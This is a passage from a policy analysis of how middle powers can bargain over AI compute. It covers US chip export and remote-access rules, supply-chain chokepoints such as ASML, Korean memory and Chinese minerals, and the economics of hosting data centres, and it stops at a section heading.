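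Companies could buy chips beyond the caps by becoming "validated end users", a status that had national and universal forms, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). They had to meet security standards and accept limits on where they put their chips. An American cloud provider with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

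The rule was the closest Washington has come to publishing what countries must do to get more chips. A government in the middle tier could see what it would gain by changing its policies, and so could its neighbours. But the rule also placed Poland, a NATO member, in a lower tier than Germany, and it limited what American companies could sell. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the rule's end partly to protests from industry and from US partners.

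### Individual bargains

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with negotiation. It agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, and in November 2025 it authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In the same week, the Saudi crown prince raised a pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. No published text makes either conditional on the other, but such a pledge could have had much less influence on chip sales under fixed caps.

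The US government also bargained over chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July agreed to let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the resumption was part of an agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The H200 terms followed five months later. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

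Case-by-case bargaining lets Washington ask each buyer for whatever that buyer can best provide. It also makes American promises less valuable, since a government that buys chips this year cannot know next year's terms. Even the rules in force were unclear for a time. The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. In guidance dated May 31, more than a year after enforcement stopped, BIS (2026) confirmed that it did.

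### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A company that cannot import chips can rent access to them in another country. For example, a developer in Beijing can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there, and download the finished weights. American law allowed this for years because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that remote access is not an export, and that advice also covered rented computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

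In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access much as it controls shipments. The administration then issued a rule without waiting for the Senate, and it took effect on November 19. BIS, unusually, stated in its press release (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

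The rule leaves the rental service alone and controls the chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for any advanced chip that they know will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or

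12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is a little over a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and DeepSeek's cluster was small for a leading model.

Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, which puts it above the threshold. If the rental began before the rule, the operator has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If it begins now, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which itself needs a licence. The operator must count chips in separate buildings together if a network joins them into a single system. Chips installed in foreign-made servers are also covered, because the usual exemption for goods with little American content does not apply. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Officials review applications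 case by case, so Washington can still grant licences in exchange for concessions.

BIS has a stronger legal basis for this rule than it had for the June directive on Anthropic's models, because physical chips clearly fall under export law. However, Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it apparently does not apply to a Chinese company renting chips that have never left the United States, though the House bill would. A Chinese developer could also avoid the rule by serving its users from many small, unconnected sites, each below the threshold. This would work much better for inference than for training, because each inference request is a separate job, whereas training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

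### What the November rule asks of other countries

The rule also gives Washington new ways to pressure host states. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. At present, a company in Germany or India with no Chinese parent generally needs no licence to buy chips for its own use, so its government now has a reason to avoid being added.

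Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system, and companies involved risk being put on a trade blacklist. Clayton and colleagues identify joint threats like these as the main source of a dominant state's power, because a country that tolerates evasion over chips could also lose trade in other goods. The United States wants foreign governments to police their own data centres in return for avoiding these penalties.

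American companies are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if exporters report regularly on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. As a result, more of the compute in these countries will probably belong to American cloud providers, which also have to obey any other order from Washington. A country that wants its own data centres as a source of bargaining power will find them harder to build.

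Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule deletes the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. An American developer that wants to keep its weights in a foreign data centre no longer faces that control, although the June directive showed that the government can quickly create another.

### Effects on Chinese developers

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

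Comparing the two data centres exaggerates the national gap. Epoch AI's customs-based figures put 10% of the world's AI compute in China and 72% in the United States. That gives China about a seventh of the American total, twice the ratio between the two data centres. Neither ratio isolates the effect of chip controls, because American companies also spend more on AI and controls on chipmaking equipment hold Huawei back.

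Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, Singapore, November 2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and the November rule allows for licences and small volumes, but it suggests that rented chips matter a great deal to at least one leading Chinese developer.

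Critics reply that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In December 2026, the news site TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Serving live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to unfamiliar chips than training is.

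It is hard to say how much of this substitution the controls caused, because the Chinese government was already pursuing it. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip they could legally import. The controls probably sped up the substitution, and more American sales would not necessarily have stopped it.

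### Strict limits or wide sales

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues for strict limits in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS argues that Chinese companies could use them to train and run models for cyber-espionage and weapons development. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

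Supporters of wider sales want foreign buyers to stay dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Programmers who write for Nvidia's software have to redo much of their work to switch to another company's chips. Nvidia's sales also take business from Huawei.

Selling chips to a country gives Washington leverage only gradually, because it can withhold only future chips. With the world's AI compute growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that had to stop buying would have about 30% of the compute it needed to keep pace after one year (1 ÷ 3.3), and 9% after two. That is a serious threat, but the buyer could use those years and all its existing chips to develop a substitute. An American order can end a rental in a day, so if dependence were the only aim, Washington should prefer renting chips to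 China over selling them.

The case for strict limits seems stronger for China, because a government determined to replace American chips is unlikely to let its companies depend on them. The case for wide sales is better for most other countries, which have no equivalent of Huawei. That argument is the basis of the American AI exports programme, which President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but the packages remain subject to export controls.

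Selling chips does not ensure that buyers use American models on them. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services within two weeks of its release in January 2025. The November rule restricts compute for Chinese companies, but a Malaysian bank can still download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips. The exports programme tries to prevent this by selling chips and models together, but a customer who dislikes the model, or fears losing access to it, can install another. The ability to switch models is a useful fallback for a middle power, provided it has the chips.

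### What Congress has decided

As of December 9, 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls by law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills and that lawmakers expected to pass it within days. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had succeeded in getting a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill. Support for tighter controls grew after senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips being diverted to China. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer based in Singapore, took part in smuggling, which the company denies.

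The AI Overwatch Act would bar American chipmakers from selling chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case, belongs to the generation before Blackwell. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

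A statutory ban would also change what the president can bargain with. Since 2025 the administration has treated access to better chips as something it can offer Beijing in trade talks and later withdraw. Unless the final text lets the president waive the ban, Washington could not offer Blackwell chips for a year and a half, and the best chip it could offer would be the older H200.

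## Whether suppliers of chipmaking machines, memory and minerals can bargain with them

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Netherlands and chemicals and silicon from Japan. TSMC then joins each processor to memory from South Korea. Chinese refineries process most of the world's supply of several minerals used in the chips and the equipment around them. Any of these countries could, in principle, interrupt the supply of American AI chips.

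In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that middle powers look for positions like these instead of trying to build frontier models. Leicht calls them bottlenecks, meaning whatever still limits the gains from AI once intelligence is cheap. Examples include robotics, industrial data and the compute supply chain, where the Netherlands and Taiwan are the obvious cases. Leicht advises countries to bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI grows in importance. A country's contribution must also be valuable enough that a great power can't simply exploit the country's dependence on its models and chips, which is much harder to achieve than a high market share.

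The shares below are very high. They come from Akimitsu, except the memory share, which combines the figures for SK hynix and Samsung in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The last column is a rough judgement based on how factories use each input.

| Input | Main supplier | Share | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | 92% | Within weeks |
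| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Within weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean companies | about 83% | Weeks to a few months |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A year or more for new machines, much sooner for servicing |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% | When stocks run out, probably after months |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | When stocks run out, probably after months |

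None of these cut-offs would switch off a chip that is already running. A supplier of machines or minerals has to wait for stocks to run down, and the other side can use that time to retaliate or find substitutes.

### Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory

Taiwan can't usefully threaten to withhold chips from the United States, although it looks like the supplier with the strongest bargaining position. Nobody else makes the most advanced processors in comparable volume, and a new factory takes years to build. But Taiwan would lose even more than its customers if it stopped supplying them. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North America, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

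In September 2025 Taiwan tried to use its chips as leverage against a weaker country, South Africa, in a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office in Pretoria. It announced limits on chip exports and suspended them two days later. Taiwan's factories are also becoming easier to replace, since TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona.

South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding). The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Which of the two leads matters a great deal to the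 companies but very little to the government in Seoul, because their combined share was 79% in the first quarter and 83% in the second.

Memory is scarce. Worldwide sales of DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, rose 24.5% in the third quarter to $192.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Samsung and SK hynix took about $128 billion of that. TrendForce expects contract prices to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

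So far the two companies have used this scarcity to make money. To use it to secure access to AI models, the government would have to persuade them to favour developers that offer Korea something besides a high price. Long-term contracts with price ceilings already cover about half of all DRAM purchases, so the companies have less memory left to redirect. The closest Korea has come to a wider bargain was in October 2025, when OpenAI announced memory supply partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix and plans for data centres in South Korea, but no guarantee of access to future models.

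An outright Korean embargo would be very expensive, and Washington could easily retaliate by withholding the permission Samsung and SK hynix need to import equipment for their memory factories in China.

### New machines and servicing

A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's pattern onto silicon. ASML has a monopoly only on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so the argument over servicing machines in Chinese factories is about DUV.

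According to *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026), the Trump administration confronted ASML in June 2026 about a possible exception, an EUV machine that it suspected had reached China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) stresses how hard it would be to copy a machine even if China has one.

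Stopping new machines and stopping repairs have quite different effects. Suppose a factory has 20 machines and plans to add five this year. If ASML stops deliveries, the factory ends the year with 20, which is 20% below plan but no worse than before. If ASML also stops servicing, and 3% of the remaining machines break down for good each month, about 14 are left after a year:

20 × 0.97¹² ≈ 13.9.

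If other technicians can repair two of every three breakdowns, the monthly loss falls to 1% and about 18 machines survive. The numbers are invented, but the result depends on who else can do the repairs.

Servicing gives ASML continuing influence over machines it has already sold. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that ASML would lose that influence if it stopped, and believes that others would take over DUV repairs at once. He compares export controls to leaving someone in a desert and cutting off their food, which makes them plant a garden faster, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026). ASML also has a commercial reason to argue for continued servicing. According to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), China provided 33% of its revenue in 2025, and servicing brings in steadier income than sales.

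Fouquet's argument is much weaker for EUV machines. No other company makes them, so TSMC or Samsung would struggle to find replacement technicians and parts. In theory, the Dutch government could therefore seriously damage American AI by stopping EUV servicing. But it would have to do most of that damage in Taiwan and South Korea, where factories make the processors and memory for American chips, and it has no quarrel with either country.

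ASML could not fall back on customers in Europe either. The company said it sold "absolutely nothing" there in 2026 (Shilov, 2026).

### Who controls a Dutch machine

The Netherlands has legal authority over ASML's exports, but the United States also has some. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Washington could block the export of those parts. American export law also covers some chipmaking equipment made abroad, just as it covers Taiwanese chips. When BIS widened those equipment rules in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had adopted similar controls, which gave both governments a reason to keep their controls close to American ones.

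Dutch decisions over the past seven years fit this pattern. In 2019, after American lobbying, the government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. In 2023 it agreed with Washington and Tokyo to restrict the more advanced DUV machines as well. Shortly before those restrictions took full effect in January 2024, it partly revoked a licence for several shipments, reportedly after another American request. The Netherlands has its own security concerns about China and may have agreed with some of these measures. In return, it mainly received the right to keep issuing the licences itself.

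Congress may further limit allies' ability to bargain over chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, one of the export-control bills in the annual defence package, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Companies would need a licence to service equipment in Chinese chip factories. Foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt. The rules would expire after five years.

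According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), and on December 9 he flew to Washington to lobby against the bill. In public, at least, the Dutch have protested and made visits but have not threatened to hold back machines. Leicht did not have this in mind: the country with the most complete monopoly in the supply chain is asking the United States for an exemption.

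China is working on replacements for the chipmaking machines it can still buy. In July 2026, *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines* (NL Times, 2026) relayed a report that China would start large-scale production of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV machine. Analysts quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) did not think this endangered ASML's dominance unless the United States intervened. If they are right, a ban on ASML's sales to China would give Chinese machine makers customers they would otherwise struggle to win.

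### Japan's experience in 2019

Akimitsu finds that five companies supply 90% of the world's silicon wafers and that another five have 70% of the market for chip factory equipment. Two of the wafer makers and one of the equipment makers are Japanese. Industry estimates usually put Japanese companies' share of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, at about 90%.

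Japan used this position against South Korea in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. It began to require a separate licence for each shipment of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third chipmaking chemical. Korean factories kept running because Japan continued to grant licences. The Korean government paid for research into substitutes, and Korean companies soon replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride they had bought from Japan. Photoresist was harder to copy and still came mostly from Japanese companies.

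Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new Korean government proposed to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. Japan may have got what it wanted, but only after nearly four years and a Korean election, and its chemical companies had lost business that did not fully return.

### China's mineral controls

China has used its position as a supplier more forcefully than any American ally has. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. Licensing lets officials delay individual shipments and learn from applications which foreign companies use the metals and for what. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply, Akimitsu notes, but Washington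 kept its controls.

Rare earths proved more effective. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, disk drives and cooling fans. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the metals, and within about two months several car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had paused production. That summer the United States lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to restore supplies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again was part of the same deal.

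On October 9, 2025 China greatly expanded its export controls. It added five more rare earths and required licences for certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The scheme closely resembled America's rules for foreign-made products.

Beijing objected most to an American rule from September that extended trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl. China suspended its October controls for a year and, in November, also suspended its gallium ban.

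China had therefore won substantial concessions within a month, though not an end to the controls on advanced chips. The same pressure may have contributed to Washington's later decision to allow sales of the H200, but no published evidence shows that it did.

Beijing can still threaten to reinstate its gallium ban. It extended the ban's suspension by only two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the date to the current trade truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

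China succeeded where the Netherlands has not mainly because it doesn't depend on the United States for its defence and gives up very little income by withholding minerals. The world's annual output of gallium is worth far less than the roughly $10 billion of DRAM that Samsung and SK hynix sell in a week.

The controls also prompted buyers to look elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. In the same month the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries can be built outside China because geology explains little of its dominance, as Akimitsu shows. Many countries refine aluminium ore, and gallium, which has no ore of its own, is a by-product of that process.

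Supply is still often less diverse than it looks. China makes only about half of the world's high-purity gallium, according to Merchant, but most of the other refiners start with Chinese metal.

### Australia's minerals plan

Merchant wants Australia to build the alternative supply and use it in negotiations over frontier AI. The projected shares, all of processed supply from outside China, differ greatly by mineral:

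- neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals: about 68% in 2030;
- dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures: about 40% in 2030;
- gallium: 32% in 2028–29, or 55% if the American company Alcoa adds a second gallium plant, at its Pinjarra refinery;
- lithium: about 14% in 2030, well behind Chile and Argentina.

Merchant thinks only the first of these shares is high enough for Australia to negotiate from strength, and recommends the Pinjarra plant to raise gallium's share to that level. The projections assume that every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity, which would be unusual in mining.

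China has often sold processed minerals below foreign competitors' costs, so a new refinery needs both customers and protection from low prices. Australia's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve is supposed to guarantee purchases at a minimum price. It will also be able to buy output that has no contracted buyer and send it to allies if China cuts off supplies.

A supplier's bargaining power depends on demand as well as its share of supply. The first gallium plant, at Wagerup, has a design capacity of 100 tonnes a year. If that is 32% of supply from outside China, the total is about 310 tonnes, and Pinjarra would have to add about 160 tonnes to bring the two plants' share to 55%. Other suppliers outside China would produce about 210 tonnes. American manufacturers use only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, although Japan and other allies use much more. The second plant would make the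 allies considerably less vulnerable to China, but it would also make it easier for them to manage without any one supplier, including Australia.

Australia's control over these supplies is also limited. Alcoa owns both refineries, and the American and Japanese governments have backed the Wagerup project. Merchant's 68% for magnet metals covers "Australian-owned or Australian-sourced" production, and the Australian company Lynas does much of its refining in Malaysia, whose government could stop exports.

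Minerals have helped Australia get the US government's attention. At a White House meeting in October 2025, the two governments agreed on a critical minerals framework and promised to negotiate a technology agreement. They had not concluded the technology agreement by August 2026.

### Pax Silica

The United States is also organising its suppliers into a group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains from minerals to models. By September 2026 the group had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU joined in late June, after initial opposition from France.

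Membership can help a supplier. A group of allied buyers could commit to purchases from a new refinery before it opens, and members could agree not to undercut one another. But members can hardly use the group to coordinate demands on the United States, which convenes it.

They may also struggle to organise elsewhere. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter barring members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording would apply equally to an independent club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

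In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two countries Leicht singles out, did not sign.

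Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, because Washington could respond with tariffs or conditions on AI chips. This is sound advice against open threats, but a supplier can still ask for something in return for reliability. South Korea, for example, could encourage its companies to deliver memory first to developers that promise to keep serving Korean customers. This offer involves no open threat, but a developer has reason to accept it only if the memory might otherwise go to a competitor.

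## Hosting data centres

A country that makes no chips and refines no gallium may still have land, electricity and officials who can issue permits quickly. American technology companies need all three. They will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and at home they face crowded power grids and growing local opposition. Every data centre they build abroad needs the host state's approval, so the host can ask for something in return. How much it can ask for depends on what it controls and on how long the company would have to wait for a site elsewhere.

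### What a host controls

A host country decides whether a company may build a data centre, and its regulators or state-owned utilities decide when the site gets electricity. It also taxes the operator, and its courts and inspectors have authority over the building. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that a host can make operators work with local partners and keep certain data in the country. It argues that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has already invested in the country than with one that serves it from another continent.

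A data centre's operator and suppliers control most of what makes it useful. The chips usually come from Nvidia and are subject to American export rules. The operator owns the cloud software that assigns work to the chips and checks customers' accounts, and its engineers can change that software remotely. The developer owns the model weights and can delete the copy in the host country while keeping its own. A government that seized the site would have ageing chips and, at best, a model that fell further behind with each new release.

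The company's investment is only partly tied to the host country. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of an AI data centre's upfront cost, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The operator can ship that equipment elsewhere if export licences allow it, or put its next generation of chips in another country. The other 20%, mostly buildings, electrical systems and cooling, has to stay.

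Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, look separately at how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. Their census covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres that their own companies ran. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates domestic ownership somewhat.

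### Two governments and one data centre

Suppose an American cloud provider runs a data centre in Sweden, and a Swedish ministry uses an American model there. Sweden can claim jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, and the United States can claim it because the provider is American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognises both principles. Which government gets its way depends on what each wants the company to do.

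The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American investigators seek a warrant for data that an American company holds, including a foreign government's files, wherever the company stores them. European data protection law restricts handing over such data, so the company may have to break either American or European law unless it can persuade a court to release it from the warrant.

If the US government tells an American provider to stop serving a Swedish ministry, an engineer in Seattle can close the account within minutes. A Swedish court can order the provider's local subsidiary to restore the service and fine it for refusing, but the people able to restore it may be in the United States, where doing so would be illegal.

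Like Portugal in the earlier example, Sweden can cut off the site's electricity, but that would shut down only one building, whereas a US government order would shut down the whole company.

Merchant considers the same problem in Australia and concludes that contracts and Australian law offer real ways to resist an American order but don't guarantee success. The Australian government is taking this risk with its most sensitive work. Amazon will operate its A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due to open in 2027, and the government has no alternative platform at that classification level.

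American companies operate many data centres outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, worth a total of $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of the value was 56%.

These figures probably understate the American share, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. If they had left those projects out, the American share would have been

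48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75%.

The true figure could still be lower, because local companies may run many of the unidentified projects. The data also measure investment as a proxy for computing power, and they end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest AI projects.

Hosts have some choice about whose companies they depend on. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) compared the locations of American and Chinese cloud data centres in October 2023 with trade and security ties. Countries that imported more from the United States or China hosted more of that country's cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host its companies, even after allowing for trade. The researchers think this pattern reflects hosts' own decisions more than pressure from Washington or Beijing. American chip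 controls have since made it harder for Chinese companies to offer an equally good alternative.

Some host governments try to limit the operator's power. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes governments that insist on full operational control and, in some cases, majority local ownership. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act provides for four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter ownership and location rules for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give customers more control over infrastructure and data but often only change how customers depend on the seller.

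### What a year's delay costs

Governments often try to attract data centres with cheap electricity and low taxes. The Carnegie study argues that they should focus on time to power, the time from a data centre's approval until its chips are running. Its financial model compares the value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Judging by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a data centre of that size would hold just under 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

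The model covers twelve years of operation. It estimates the cost of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes, and assumes that the operator rents out its chips for $10 an hour at first, keeps 70% of them busy and replaces them every four years. At the end of the twelve years, it adds a resale value of eight times average annual earnings. It discounts future income by about 6% a year and averages two cases, one in which the site starts on its own gas generators and one in which it waits for a grid connection.

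An American site is worth roughly $10 billion on these assumptions. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers costs $172 million.

The cost of delay may look low for a site that earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full. But the operator still gets its twelve years of revenue, only later, and it also pays for most of the chips later. Postponing $10 billion by a year at a discount rate of 6% costs

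10 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion,

which is very close to the model's figure. The loss would be larger if the operator had already paid for chips that sat idle, or if a developer lost customers because a competitor released a better model first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss both possibilities, but discounting alone is enough to explain the $550 million.

The study gives the time to power for five countries in its text and puts most of the others at two to three years. The last column below is each country's gap with the United States, in years, multiplied by $550 million.

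| Country | Time to power | Value of a 100 MW site's gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | about $90 million gained |
| United States | 24 months | none |
| Britain | 34 months | about $460 million lost |
| South Korea | 40 months | about $730 million lost |
| Germany | 42 months | about $825 million lost |

The Emirati figure doesn't include delays from the war in the Gulf. In the model's overall ranking, the Emirates come first and the United States second. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

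The national times are rough estimates based on completed projects, announced projects and the researchers' own judgement, and the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. They also start counting when a company announces a project or begins construction, which leaves out most of the earlier work on land and planning permits. This omission is serious for a host government, which controls planning more directly than almost anything else. The study uses about three and a half years for data centres that the company Colt built or is building in Mumbai and Chennai, but reports elsewhere that Colt took six years to open a site in Mumbai after buying the land.

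The assumption that a site earns the same revenue in every country is a bigger problem for the ranking. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so just over 3% more revenue would offset a year's delay. Cloud prices in most of the ten countries fall within a 10% band, and South Korea's are 23% higher. Differences in revenue could therefore easily outweigh differences in speed. This matters less for training, since a developer can sell the finished model anywhere.

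Governments can often shorten the wait for power without spending much. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because it lets them connect before it has upgraded the transmission lines and reduces their output when the lines are full. Charging for a place in the queue also helps. Industry insiders told the Carnegie researchers that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay. Gas turbines on site can save a year or more, but large ones now take two to three years or longer to arrive.

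### The most a host can charge

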